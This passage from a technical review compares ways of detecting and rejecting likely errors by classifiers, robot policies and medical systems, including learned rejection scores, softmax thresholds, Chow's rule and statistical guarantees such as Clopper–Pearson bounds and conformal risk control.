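In tests on a real robot arm with tasks left out of the training, this score ranked failed moments above successful ones 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the best baseline and 60% for the better version of SAFE, which also needs recorded failures. In simulation, SAFE did better on unseen tasks, with 87% against 79%. The real-robot test was small, with ten failures for each of six tasks. Oddly, for pouring coffee beans, the progress score reached 84% when that task was left out of the training but only 26% when it was included. The method can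 also miss failures that happen while the robot is on schedule, such as spilling the beans.

A monitor may not need the policy's activations at all. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, trained one network to estimate the risk of failure from the camera images, and another to predict how that risk will change if the robot carries out its next planned movements. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk is too high. For a failed attempt that lasts $T$ steps, the training target at step $t$ is

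$$y_t = \frac{t}{T-1}$$

and for a successful attempt it is always 0. The target grows steadily towards the end of a failed attempt, so nobody has to mark when the failure began.

Their main measure rewards early alarms on failed attempts and silence on successful ones. A monitor that never raises an alarm, or always raises one at the first step, scores 0.5. With the policy OpenVLA in simulation, ReAP scored 0.701 and the better version of SAFE scored 0.622. ReAP also had the highest score with three other policies in simulation, and on two of three tasks with a real robot. A stripped-down version, which judged each image by averaged features from a general-purpose vision model, scored 0.635 with OpenVLA. In that test, a monitor using a camera image and a record of past failures did at least as well as SAFE, which uses the policy's own activations.

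## Do learned rejection scores beat a plain confidence threshold?

Learned rejection scores usually don't beat a plain confidence threshold for image classifiers. ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers did better than softmax confidence in the papers that introduced them, but no method did so reliably in two independent benchmarks published in 2022. Learned scores did better on some datasets, once by a wide margin, but much worse on others.

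### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built the larger benchmark, FD-Shifts, because related research fields were testing their rejection scores on different data with different measures. Nobody had compared ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor with one another, although all three learn a confidence score during training.

FD-Shifts uses SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and three datasets that are closer to real applications. iWildCam has photographs from wildlife cameras, CAMELYON has microscope images of tissue that may contain a tumour, and BREEDS has ImageNet photographs sorted into broad categories.

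Jaeger and colleagues tested the base models on familiar images, on images from new classes and on two kinds of covariate shift. Under sub-class shift, the image comes from a new source (tissue from another hospital, for example) or shows a new variety of a known class (an unseen breed of dog). Under corruption shift, one of 15 distortions degrades the image at one of five strengths.

The base models were a small convolutional network for SVHN, VGG-13 for the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 for the rest. Most results are averages over five training runs. The main measure was AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, because it reflects both the base model's errors and how well the score ranks them.

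The table gives AURC on familiar images, multiplied by 1,000, so 62.3 means an average selective risk of 6.23% over all coverages. The second column is for Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the softmax probabilities from 50 runs with random units switched off.

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | Softmax, average of 50 runs | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers, abstention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 |
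| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.68 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, but they count the average of 50 runs as a softmax baseline, along with plain softmax confidence. Plain confidence didn't have the lowest AURC on any of these six datasets. The average beat it on all six, but needs up to 50 times the computation at runtime.

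ConfidNet halved the AURC on CAMELYON, more than doubled it on iWildCam and made little difference elsewhere. Short training can't fully explain the iWildCam result, because ConfidNet made eight passes through the data there and only four on CAMELYON, where it did best, compared with 220 on CIFAR-10. However, CAMELYON has just two classes, while iWildCam has many animal species. A faulty implementation is unlikely, because Jaeger and colleagues reproduced the original results for each method.

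On changed images that still belonged to a known class, ConfidNet did better than softmax confidence in two of six tests. It lowered the AURC from 143 to 132 on tissue from another hospital, and from 93.0 to 88.8 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The only large difference in the other four tests was on iWildCam, where ConfidNet again did much worse. On images from new classes, scores designed to detect unusual inputs did better.

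The abstention score that Deep Gamblers learns did worse than softmax confidence on four of the six datasets. But when Jaeger and colleagues instead averaged the softmax probabilities of a Deep Gamblers network over 50 runs, they got the lowest AURC of any method on BREEDS, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Training with the option to abstain seems to have improved the classifier more than it improved the rejection score.

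### How a better ranking can leave more errors

Corbière and colleagues originally judged ConfidNet by how well it ranked errors. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction is rated more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC doesn't depend on how many errors there are.

Suppose a base model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images and its monitor has an AUROC of 0.85. A change in training then makes the model misclassify 50 more images, which the monitor ranks as the least reliable of all. The AUROC rises to 0.90 because a third of the errors are now trivial to find, but the system is worse. At 80% coverage, the monitor uses 50 of its 200 rejections on the new errors, so it accepts more of the old ones.

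On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence (88.9% against 87.4%) but a worse AURC (72.7 against 70.2, where lower is better). The base model used with ConfidNet classified 73.3% of the images correctly, compared with 75.1% for the one used with softmax confidence.

ConfidNet did not cause that difference, since it leaves the base model's predictions unchanged. Jaeger and colleagues used a validation set to decide, separately for each score, whether to train the base model with dropout, and they chose it for ConfidNet but not for softmax confidence. Elsewhere in the study, they report a softmax AURC of 77.4 for a CIFAR-100 network with the same 73.3% accuracy, so ConfidNet was about 6% better at equal accuracy.

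The right comparison depends on what the engineers can change. A hospital that has bought a finished classifier should compare scores on that classifier, and ConfidNet would have done better in this comparison on CIFAR-100. A team that is still training its classifier should compare complete systems, and in that comparison softmax confidence on the more accurate network did better. Rabanser and Papernot similarly warn that a higher AUROC does not guarantee higher accuracy among the accepted predictions.

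### Softmax scores that round to 1

Some earlier comparisons put softmax confidence at a disadvantage because of rounding. In the usual 32-bit format, a probability very close to 1 rounds to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens once the higher raw score exceeds the other by more than about 17. Predictions with gaps of 20 and 30 then both get a confidence of 1, so no threshold can separate them, although their raw scores still differ.

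Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they used 16-bit numbers to save disk space and the rankings became much worse. They then found that even 32 bits were too few for a vision transformer, a larger type of network, which had been pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, 82% of its confidences rounded to 1. Switching to 64-bit numbers lowered the AURC from 3.48 to 0.95 and raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%, without any change to the network.

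An error of this size can reverse a comparison. Jaeger and colleagues also tested a score that measures how far the model's internal features for an image are from those for the training images. This score had an AURC of 1.48 on the same dataset. It would have looked more than twice as good as the 32-bit softmax baseline, but it was worse than softmax confidence computed without the error.

They recommend either converting the raw scores to 64 bits or dividing them by a temperature before the softmax, both of which add almost no computation. But rounding doesn't explain ConfidNet's original gains, because its effect on small convolutional networks was tiny. For VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, the AURC was 5.620 with 32 bits and 5.617 with 64.

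### Nine scores on medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets. Three had 28-by-28-pixel images of colon tissue, kidney cells and abdominal organs. The other three had larger images, consisting of 26,684 chest X-rays, 780 breast ultrasound scans and about 88,000 retinal photographs.

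The scores included softmax confidence, ConfidNet, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of three networks, and TrustScore, which compares an image's distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest one of any other class. Bernhardt and colleagues trained each model five times and used the same network design and training dropout for every method. In an earlier study that trained only some of its networks with dropout, a gain credited to a better score could have come from dropout instead.

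They measured AUROC and the share of errors that a monitor misses when it falsely rejects 20% of the correct predictions. Unlike Jaeger and colleagues, they deliberately avoided risk-coverage curves, because an ensemble usually makes fewer errors than a single network, so its curve can be lower even if it ranks its errors no better. That objection is sound for comparing how well scores rank errors, but it also means their measures don't count the errors an ensemble prevents.

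No method beat softmax confidence consistently across the six datasets. AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, much better than chance, but on most of them the monitors missed a large share of the errors at the 20% false-rejection rate. Ensembles raised accuracy on all six, for example from 90.2% to 92.1% on the abdominal organs, but did not consistently rank the remaining errors better. TrustScore did well on some datasets and poorly on the kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's internal features separated the classes less clearly.

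Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other network designs and reached the same result, but they left ConfidNet out of the repeats because of the computation it required. Their evidence against learned scores is therefore narrower than their evidence against the other methods. The breast ultrasound test set was also small, with about 156 scans and roughly 40 errors, so they could have detected only a large difference between scores on it.

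### AUGRC and the most confident mistakes

The results of both benchmarks depend on the metric used to summarize a monitor's performance. Traub and colleagues, some of whom had worked on FD-Shifts, later objected to the extra weight that AURC gives to confident errors. When 1,000 predictions are ranked from most to least confident, an error in the first counts roughly eleven times as much as one in the middle, because selective risk divides by the number of accepted predictions, which is very small at low coverage.

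Their replacement is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. It averages the remaining error rate over all coverages, so the denominator is always the total number of inputs and an error in first place counts only twice as much as one in the middle. If $a$ is the base model's accuracy,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term is the amount that imperfect ranking adds, and the second is what would remain if the ranking were perfect. Raising accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always lowers AUGRC, but it does not always lower AURC.

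In the earlier example of 1,000 images with 100 errors, the three-level score has an AUROC of 0.863. The formula gives

$$0.137 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.017$$

If the coverage were picked at random, the monitor would accept an average of 17 wrong predictions per 1,000 inputs. It would accept 50 with a random score and 5 with a perfect one.

Traub and colleagues rescored FD-Shifts with the new measure. On CIFAR-10, the abstention score of Deep Gamblers rose from eighth to third among 13 scores, while a Monte Carlo dropout score fell from fifth to seventh. In the run they examined, Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking, but the dropout score did better on AURC because a few confident errors had raised the selective risk of Deep Gamblers at low coverage. Traub and colleagues found that the images behind both methods' most confident errors were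 ambiguous or mislabelled.

This is a good reason to inspect confident errors before basing a comparison on them. If their labels are correct, a safety engineer may still want to give these errors more weight.

Softmax confidence remained hard to beat consistently under the new measure, AUGRC, and ConfidNet's results were still mixed. AUGRC is an average error rate, so it also shows how much each difference would matter in use. Compared with softmax confidence, ConfidNet accepted about 3.8 fewer errors per 1,000 inputs on CAMELYON and 0.2 fewer on CIFAR-10, but 34 more on iWildCam.

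### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer work, such as Shin and Kim's, mostly still treats softmax confidence as the standard baseline. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and concludes that elaborate alternatives rarely detect errors better than scores from a single run of the network. It also cites a benchmark on medical images under changed conditions, in which no score was consistently the best.

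In Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 experiments, ensembles beat softmax confidence. This is better evidence for averaging several networks, which still uses softmax probabilities, than for training a separate monitor.

There is less evidence on learned scores for large pretrained models. Jaeger and colleagues did not test ConfidNet or Deep Gamblers on their vision transformer. Srinivasan and Nordström report the strongest result in favour of a learned monitor, using the camera-position model VGGT. But VGGT isn't a classifier, so its confidence isn't a softmax probability and may be an easier baseline to beat.

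A rule that used more information also did better than a threshold in medical question answering. Kan (2026), in *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied a system that retrieves documents such as drug labels and research abstracts and determines which medical claims they support. The simple version applies fixed thresholds to scores for support, conflict and limiting conditions. The full selector also uses the type of question. For example, it gives priority to a conditional answer when the question is about using a drug in pregnancy, even if the documents contain some support.

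| Data | Selector | Coverage | Selective risk | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | Tuned threshold | 98.7% | 4.2% | 13 of 310 |
| Development set | Full selector | 96.2% | 1.0% | 3 of 302 |
| Test set | Tuned threshold | 95.9% | 4.9% | 15 of 306 |
| Test set | Full selector | 95.9% | 2.6% | 8 of 306 |

The counts in the last column follow from Kan's rates. On the development set, the full selector accepted eight fewer claims than the threshold, so lower coverage could explain part of its lower risk, but not all of it. Even if the threshold had rejected eight more claims, all of them unsupported, five of the 302 claims it still accepted would have been unsupported, a risk of 1.7%.

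The test set is the better guide, because Kan tuned the threshold on the development set and both selectors happened to have the same coverage on the test set. The gain was smaller there, and a difference of seven errors could be due to chance. The labels are also in doubt. A human review checked 100 of them against official sources and agreed with 73. Most disagreements were about whether support was full or conditional, but in five cases, a rate as large as the risks in the table, the original label recorded a conflict where the review found support.

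The full selector is a set of hand-written rules with 141 numerical constants, not a learned rejection score. A version that kept the same rules but used a trained model to judge the evidence had a risk of 3.0% at 95.6% coverage on the test set. The question type seems to matter most. Without it, the full selector chose the right kind of answer for 55% of the test questions, down from 90%. This fits the theory that a monitor gains most from information that the plain score leaves out.

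The second medical result comes from Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained two small pretrained transformers to separate normal from abnormal cells in 917 images. An ensemble that averaged both models had an AURC of 0.0022, compared with 0.0045 for the better single model. The ensemble's AURC was lower in all five cross-validation folds, but its accuracy did not differ significantly.

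Both systems used the highest softmax probability as their score, so this is evidence for averaging two base models, not for learning a score. The ensemble was also less well calibrated, and it misclassified 14 abnormal cells as normal, compared with 10 for the single model. In cancer screening those are the most dangerous errors, and AURC counts them the same as false alarms.

The most striking result in the study is the rise in coverage without errors, from 18.3% for the single model to 72.8% for the ensemble. This measure depends entirely on where the most confident error ranks. For the single model, that error ranked about 168th of 917 images. Because AURC gives confident errors extra weight, this error alone adds about 0.0019 to the single model's AURC, or two fifths of the total. The consistent improvement across folds suggests that the ensemble's advantage is real, but its size could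 be quite different on another 917 images.

### When a learned score is worth its cost

A second model has to improve on a plain confidence threshold, which needs almost no extra computation. In the comparison of computational requirements by Bernhardt and colleagues, ConfidNet needs its own training and makes each prediction slower. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training, and Monte Carlo dropout works only with networks that contain dropout layers.

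Some simpler methods can be tried before a learned monitor. One is to compute the softmax with enough precision. Another is vector scaling, which multiplies each class's raw score by one learned number and adds another, so 43 traffic-sign classes require fitting only 86 numbers. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, vector scaling can substantially change which predictions rank as most trustworthy, for example by lowering the confidence of a class that the base model predicts too readily. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), which concerns questions about video and sound, uses vector scaling as a baseline but points out that it relies only on the final scores. A learned monitor could also use warning signs in the network's intermediate features.

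The benefit of a learned monitor over softmax confidence varies widely. On CAMELYON, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 89.2%, while ConfidNet reached 95.6% with the same accuracy. ConfidNet avoided 3.8 more errors per 1,000 inputs, which could easily justify four extra training passes in a cancer laboratory. On CIFAR-10, it took 220 passes and avoided about one more error per 4,000 inputs.

Replacing the base model can reduce accepted errors far more. Applying the AUGRC formula to the accuracy and AUROC that Jaeger and colleagues report gives about 55 accepted errors per 1,000 CIFAR-100 images for VGG-13 and 11 for the pretrained vision transformer, both with softmax confidence. But the bigger model does worse on iWildCam, where the same calculation gives 64 for the transformer and 48 for ResNet-50.

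The case for a learned score is strongest when the base model provides little confidence information to threshold, as with missed pedestrians or reconstructed body poses, or when the monitor receives useful information that the base model lacks. In either case, engineers need enough labelled errors to train the monitor and a separate set to test it.

Engineers cannot reliably predict from the benchmarks whether the result for an ordinary classifier will look like CAMELYON or iWildCam, so they have to test the learned score on their own data, with the same base model and at the coverage they intend to use.

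## How should the threshold be set, and what error rate can be promised?

A rejection score ranks predictions, but it doesn't determine how many to reject. If engineers can compare how bad an error is with how bad a rejection is, they can calculate the threshold directly. Otherwise, they can set a limit on the error rate and use labelled cases to find a threshold that meets it.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1, a rejection costs $c$ and a correct prediction costs nothing. If the prediction for an input $x$ has probability $r(x)$ of being wrong, accepting it costs $r(x)$ on average and rejecting it costs $c$. The system should therefore accept the prediction only when

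$$r(x) < c$$

This is known as Chow's rule. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described it as the optimal rejection rule for pattern recognition.

In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the base model is wrong on 2% of the most trusted group, 13% of the middle group and 60% of the least trusted group. If a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, only the least trusted group is worth rejecting. If it costs a tenth as much, the middle group is too. The total costs confirm this:

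| Rule | Accepted errors | Rejections | Total cost at $c = 0.2$ | Total cost at $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reject the worst 100 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Reject the worst 300 | 14 | 300 | 74 | 44 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |

Rejecting the middle group removes 26 errors but adds 200 rejections, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than about 7.7 rejections.

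Chow's rule compares a probability with a cost, so it depends on the values of the scores as well as their order. At $c = 0.2$, the system rejects predictions with a confidence below 0.8. In the overconfident version of the example, the lowest confidence is 0.90, so the system would accept all 1,000 predictions, for a total cost of 100 instead of 60.

The probabilities only need to be right near the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, at $c = 0.2$ the system accepts the prediction whether the predicted class has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96. If the estimates are wrong near the threshold, Chow's rule is no longer optimal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class in that case, which can help when a model is overconfident about some classes and not others.

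### When some errors cost more

In medical screening, missing a cancer does more harm than a false alarm. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general form of Chow's rule, which is to reject when every possible prediction has a higher expected loss than rejection.

Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 10, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and sending the case to a doctor has a loss of 0.5. If the probability of cancer is $p$, the expected loss is $10p$ for predicting "benign" and $1-p$ for predicting "malignant". The system should predict "benign" when $p$ is below 0.05, predict "malignant" when $p$ is above 0.5, and reject everything in between. It therefore rejects a case that is 92% likely to be benign but accepts one that is only 60% likely to be malignant, which a single confidence threshold can't do.

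Often nobody can state such costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead chooses the thresholds that maximise the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes. But two hospitals that weigh a missed cancer very differently would get the same thresholds, even though the thresholds are supposed to reflect that judgement.

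### The same rule for language models

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a version of Chow's rule for testing language models. Each question would come with a confidence target $t$. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being correct can expect a score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

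The expected score from answering is positive exactly when the model's confidence $p$ exceeds the target $t$, so the model should answer only in that case. A target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9 points. For a target of 0.75, the formula gives 3, although the paper says 2.

In Chow's terms, a wrong answer scores $1/(1-t)$ points less than a correct one, and "I don't know" scores 1 point less. Abstaining therefore loses $1-t$ times as many points as an error, so $c = 1-t$. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading corresponds to $t = 0$ and $c = 1$, so guessing is at least as good as abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gives only partial credit.

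The paper argues that the instructions should state the target, because the right penalty depends on the application. A model given the target can adjust how often it answers. If the target is hidden, a cautious model may score higher than a bold one under some penalties and lower under others.

### What a labelled sample can promise

Geifman and El-Yaniv doubted that anyone could set sensible costs for disengaging an autopilot. They proposed instead that the user choose a maximum selective risk and that the system accept as many predictions as it can within that limit. To do this, engineers need a calibration set of labelled cases that they did not use to train the base model or the rejection score.

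A threshold that keeps the error rate below the limit on the calibration set may not do so on new cases. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested the obvious method, which is to pick the threshold with the highest coverage among those that meet the limit on the calibration set. In simulations with 200 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the error rate on new cases exceeded the limit in 49 to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. A threshold can look safe because the calibration set happens to contain few errors above it, and a search over many thresholds tends to find one like this.

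A reliable promise needs a margin for luck. Suppose engineers fix the threshold beforehand, and the monitor accepts $n$ calibration cases that all turn out to be correct. If the true selective risk were 1% or more, the probability of this result would be at most $0.99^n$. To promise a risk below 1% with 95% confidence, they need this probability to be no more than 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

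To promise with 95% confidence that the error rate on accepted inputs is at most 1%, the engineers need 299 accepted cases without a single error. If the monitor accepts 70% of inputs, that takes about 430 labelled cases. The 95% describes the procedure. If the true error rate is above 1%, at most 5% of calibration sets would lead the engineers to make this promise.

A system can be much better than promised and still fail this test. If its true selective risk is 0.5%, the chance that all 299 predictions are correct is only 22%. To make the same promise, engineers need 473 accepted cases if one prediction is wrong and 628 if two are wrong.

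In general, if $e$ of $n$ accepted predictions are wrong, the upper limit $b$ on the selective risk is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of a false promise. At an error rate of $b$, the chance of seeing $e$ errors or fewer would be exactly $\delta$. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. In the example of 1,000 images, the most trusted group has 14 errors in 700 predictions, a rate of 2.0%. With 95% confidence, engineers could promise only about 3.1%.

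### Searching for a threshold

Engineers usually want to find a good threshold, not test one they have already chosen. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure does this in four steps.

1. Sort the $m$ calibration cases by their rejection score.
2. Try a threshold in the middle and calculate the upper limit on its selective risk.
3. If that limit is below the target, move to a threshold that accepts more cases. Otherwise, move to one that accepts fewer.
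4. Halve the remaining range each time, and after about $\log_2 m$ steps return the last threshold with its upper limit.

Each step is another chance to be misled by luck, so the procedure divides $\delta$ equally among the steps. With 1,000 calibration cases there are ten steps, so at 95% confidence ($\delta$ = 5%) each step gets 0.5%. This raises the number of error-free accepted cases needed to promise an error rate of at most 1% from 299 to 528.

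Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 with a network that was 93.5% accurate. They chose the threshold on about 5,000 images, tested it on about 5,000 others, and set $\delta$ to a strict 0.1%.

| Target risk | Promised limit | Risk on test images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

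The promised error rate is the limit that the procedure returns, which can be well above the target if the score ranks predictions poorly. Engineers therefore have to check this limit before they use the threshold. The proof also has a gap, because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search chooses the later ones using the same calibration cases.

Zhou and Wang avoid this gap by dividing $\delta$ among all candidate thresholds. With 1,000 candidates, however, promising an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence would require 986 accepted cases without an error. Choosing the threshold on one labelled set and testing it once on another often requires less labelled data, because the second set then needs only the original 299 accepted cases without an error.

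Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose bound, gives a looser limit on the error rate than Clopper–Pearson. For a 10% error limit, 90% confidence and 200 candidate thresholds, Zhou and Wang calculate that Clopper–Pearson needs 73 error-free accepted cases and Hoeffding needs 380. An engineer with 200 calibration cases therefore couldn't use Hoeffding to certify a system, even if it made no errors.

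### Conformal risk control

A weaker promise needs fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the average loss, where the average covers both new cases and the random choice of calibration set. Their method works for any loss with a maximum $B$ that never rises as the setting $\lambda$ becomes stricter. If $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the average loss on $n$ calibration cases and $\alpha$ is the limit, they choose the least strict setting for which

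$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The second term allows for the worst possible loss on the next case.

The remaining error rate fits this scheme if the loss is 1 when the monitor accepts a wrong prediction and 0 otherwise. A stricter threshold can turn an accepted error into a rejection but not the reverse, so it never increases the loss. In the example of 1,000 images, rejecting the worst 100 leaves 40 errors, and the formula gives 41/1,001, or 4.1%. This is within a limit of 5%, but with a limit of 4% the method would have to reject the worst 300.

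For a limit of 1%, 99 calibration cases without an accepted error are enough, compared with the 299 accepted cases needed for 95% confidence. But the engineer has no assurance about the particular threshold in use. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to a model that outlines growths in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of each growth that it misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so individual splits commonly exceeded 10%.

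A monitor can also meet a limit on the remaining error rate by rejecting everything. In *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, Li (2026) found that a classifier that links network alerts to attack techniques met its error limit in one training run by handling no alerts automatically, though this did not recur when Li retrained it. A system that accepts 5% of cases and gets every one wrong still has a remaining error rate of only 5%, because the rate is measured over all cases, including rejected ones.

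Li therefore adds a minimum coverage $\rho$. Since the remaining error rate equals coverage times selective risk, a limit of $\alpha$ on the remaining error rate then implies

$$\text{selective risk} \le \frac{\alpha}{\rho}, \qquad \text{remaining accuracy rate} \ge \rho - \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\rho = 50\%$, at most 10% of accepted predictions are wrong, and the system handles at least 45% of all cases correctly. Li also warns that a system can appear to make fewer errors by giving vaguer answers. A traffic-sign reader that reports only "speed limit" would never confuse 30 with 80, but the car couldn't use that output to set its speed.

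### Why selective risk is harder to control

Selective risk can rise when the threshold becomes stricter. Suppose a monitor accepts 100 predictions, 5 of them wrong, and a stricter threshold then rejects 20 correct ones. The same 5 errors now make up 6.25% of the 80 accepted predictions. The remaining error rate doesn't change, because it is the share of accepted errors among all predictions, including rejected ones.

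*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) assigns a loss of 1 to an accepted error, 0 to an accepted correct prediction, and $\alpha$ to a rejection. The average loss is then at most $\alpha$ exactly when the selective risk is at most $\alpha$. Rejecting an error lowers its loss from 1 to $\alpha$, but rejecting a correct prediction raises its loss from 0 to $\alpha$. The original conformal method requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, so its guarantee does not apply.

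Angelopoulos and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that the method can fail arbitrarily badly without this condition. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, work out how the failure depends on the number of thresholds and calibration cases. In their counterexample, every setting except the strictest has the same true risk $p$, which is above the limit, and the losses at different settings are independent. If $q$ is the chance that one unsafe setting looks safe on the calibration set, and there are $m$ of them, the expected risk is

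$$p\,\big(1 - (1-q)^m\big)$$

If a setting has a true risk of 10% and the limit is 5%, it will still look safe on 100 calibration cases 2.4% of the time. With 100 such settings whose results are independent, the method picks one of them 91% of the time, and the expected risk is 9.1%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the chance of picking an unsafe setting is negligible. The problem is smaller for real thresholds, because neighbouring ones accept almost the same cases and so their results are not independent.

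For $m$ settings and losses between 0 and 1, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the expected loss exceeds the limit by no more than

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}}$$

provided that the strictest setting is safe. An engineer can subtract $D$ from the limit in advance to get a valid guarantee. With 100 settings, $D$ is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases and 1.8 points for 10,000. For a limit of 1%, the correction would use up the whole allowance until there were about 32,000 calibration cases. Doubling the number of settings barely changes $D$. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the excess really can be of order $\sqrt{\ln m / n}$ for this method, so a better proof could not remove it, though a different method might do better.

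Angelopoulos uses the quality of the ranking to get a smaller correction. The excess depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration case is removed. If the score ranks predictions well, the error rate crosses the limit at one clear point and the threshold hardly moves. Removing a single case can move the threshold much further if the error rate stays close to the limit over a wide range of thresholds.

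On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% among accepted predictions, Angelopoulos estimated a correction of only 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. The estimate came from repeatedly resampling the calibration set, and no proof yet guarantees that it is large enough. The stated bound for the uncorrected method also mistakenly omits a division by coverage. The excess of 0.006 applies to the rewritten loss, so it must be divided by coverage to give the excess in selective risk, which would be 0.012 at 50% coverage.

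Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, return to promises with a stated confidence. Their method certifies a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage together, along with a lower limit on the system's usefulness after subtracting the cost of rejections. If no threshold passes, it reports that the request is infeasible. The calibration set must contain at least

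$$n \ge \frac{32\,\ln(32m/\delta)}{\pi_{\min}}$$

cases, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the minimum coverage. With 35 candidate settings and 95% confidence, this is about 3,200 cases for a minimum coverage of 10%, and ten times as many for 1%. The method certified much higher coverage than a Hoeffding-based rival on one image-segmentation dataset, but the rival did better on another.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) instead returns a set of possible answers for each case it accepts. The method is designed to keep these sets small while controlling both coverage and the risk on accepted cases.

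### When new cases come from other groups

These guarantees require the calibration cases and the new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. This assumption is reasonable when both are random samples from the same source, but it fails when a hospital buys a new scanner or a factory installs a new type of machine.

Zhou and Wang measured this effect by simulating six groups with different error rates and score distributions. They allowed a 10% chance that the selective risk would exceed its limit. In one experiment, they mixed all six groups in both the calibration and test sets. In the other, they calibrated on three groups and tested on the remaining three. The table shows how often the selective risk exceeded its limit with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

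| Limit on selective risk | Same groups | New groups | New groups, strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

At the 10% limit, coverage was 0.64 on the familiar groups and 0.62 on the new ones, so an operator who tracked only the share of cases accepted would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

The last column shows the results of a simple remedy, in which Zhou and Wang calculated a separate threshold for each calibration group and used the strictest one. At the 10% limit, this cut the failures from 27% to 1% of trials, but coverage fell from 0.62 to 0.02, so the system rejected nearly everything. At the 20% limit, coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.28. Coverage falls because each group has fewer calibration cases than the whole set, which makes every bound looser, and because the hardest group determines the threshold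 for all. Even this threshold has no guarantee for new groups, since one may be harder than any in the calibration set.

The simulated groups differed in several ways at once, so these failure rates may be higher than in practice. Zhou and Wang also tested a detector of AI-generated images on images from generators that were missing from the calibration set. At a 20% limit, the failure rate rose only from 0% to 6%. With detectors of faulty machine sounds, they had to raise the limit to 40% before the bounds certified any useful coverage. In that test, the failure rate rose from at most 2% to between 18% and 26% for three of the four scores.

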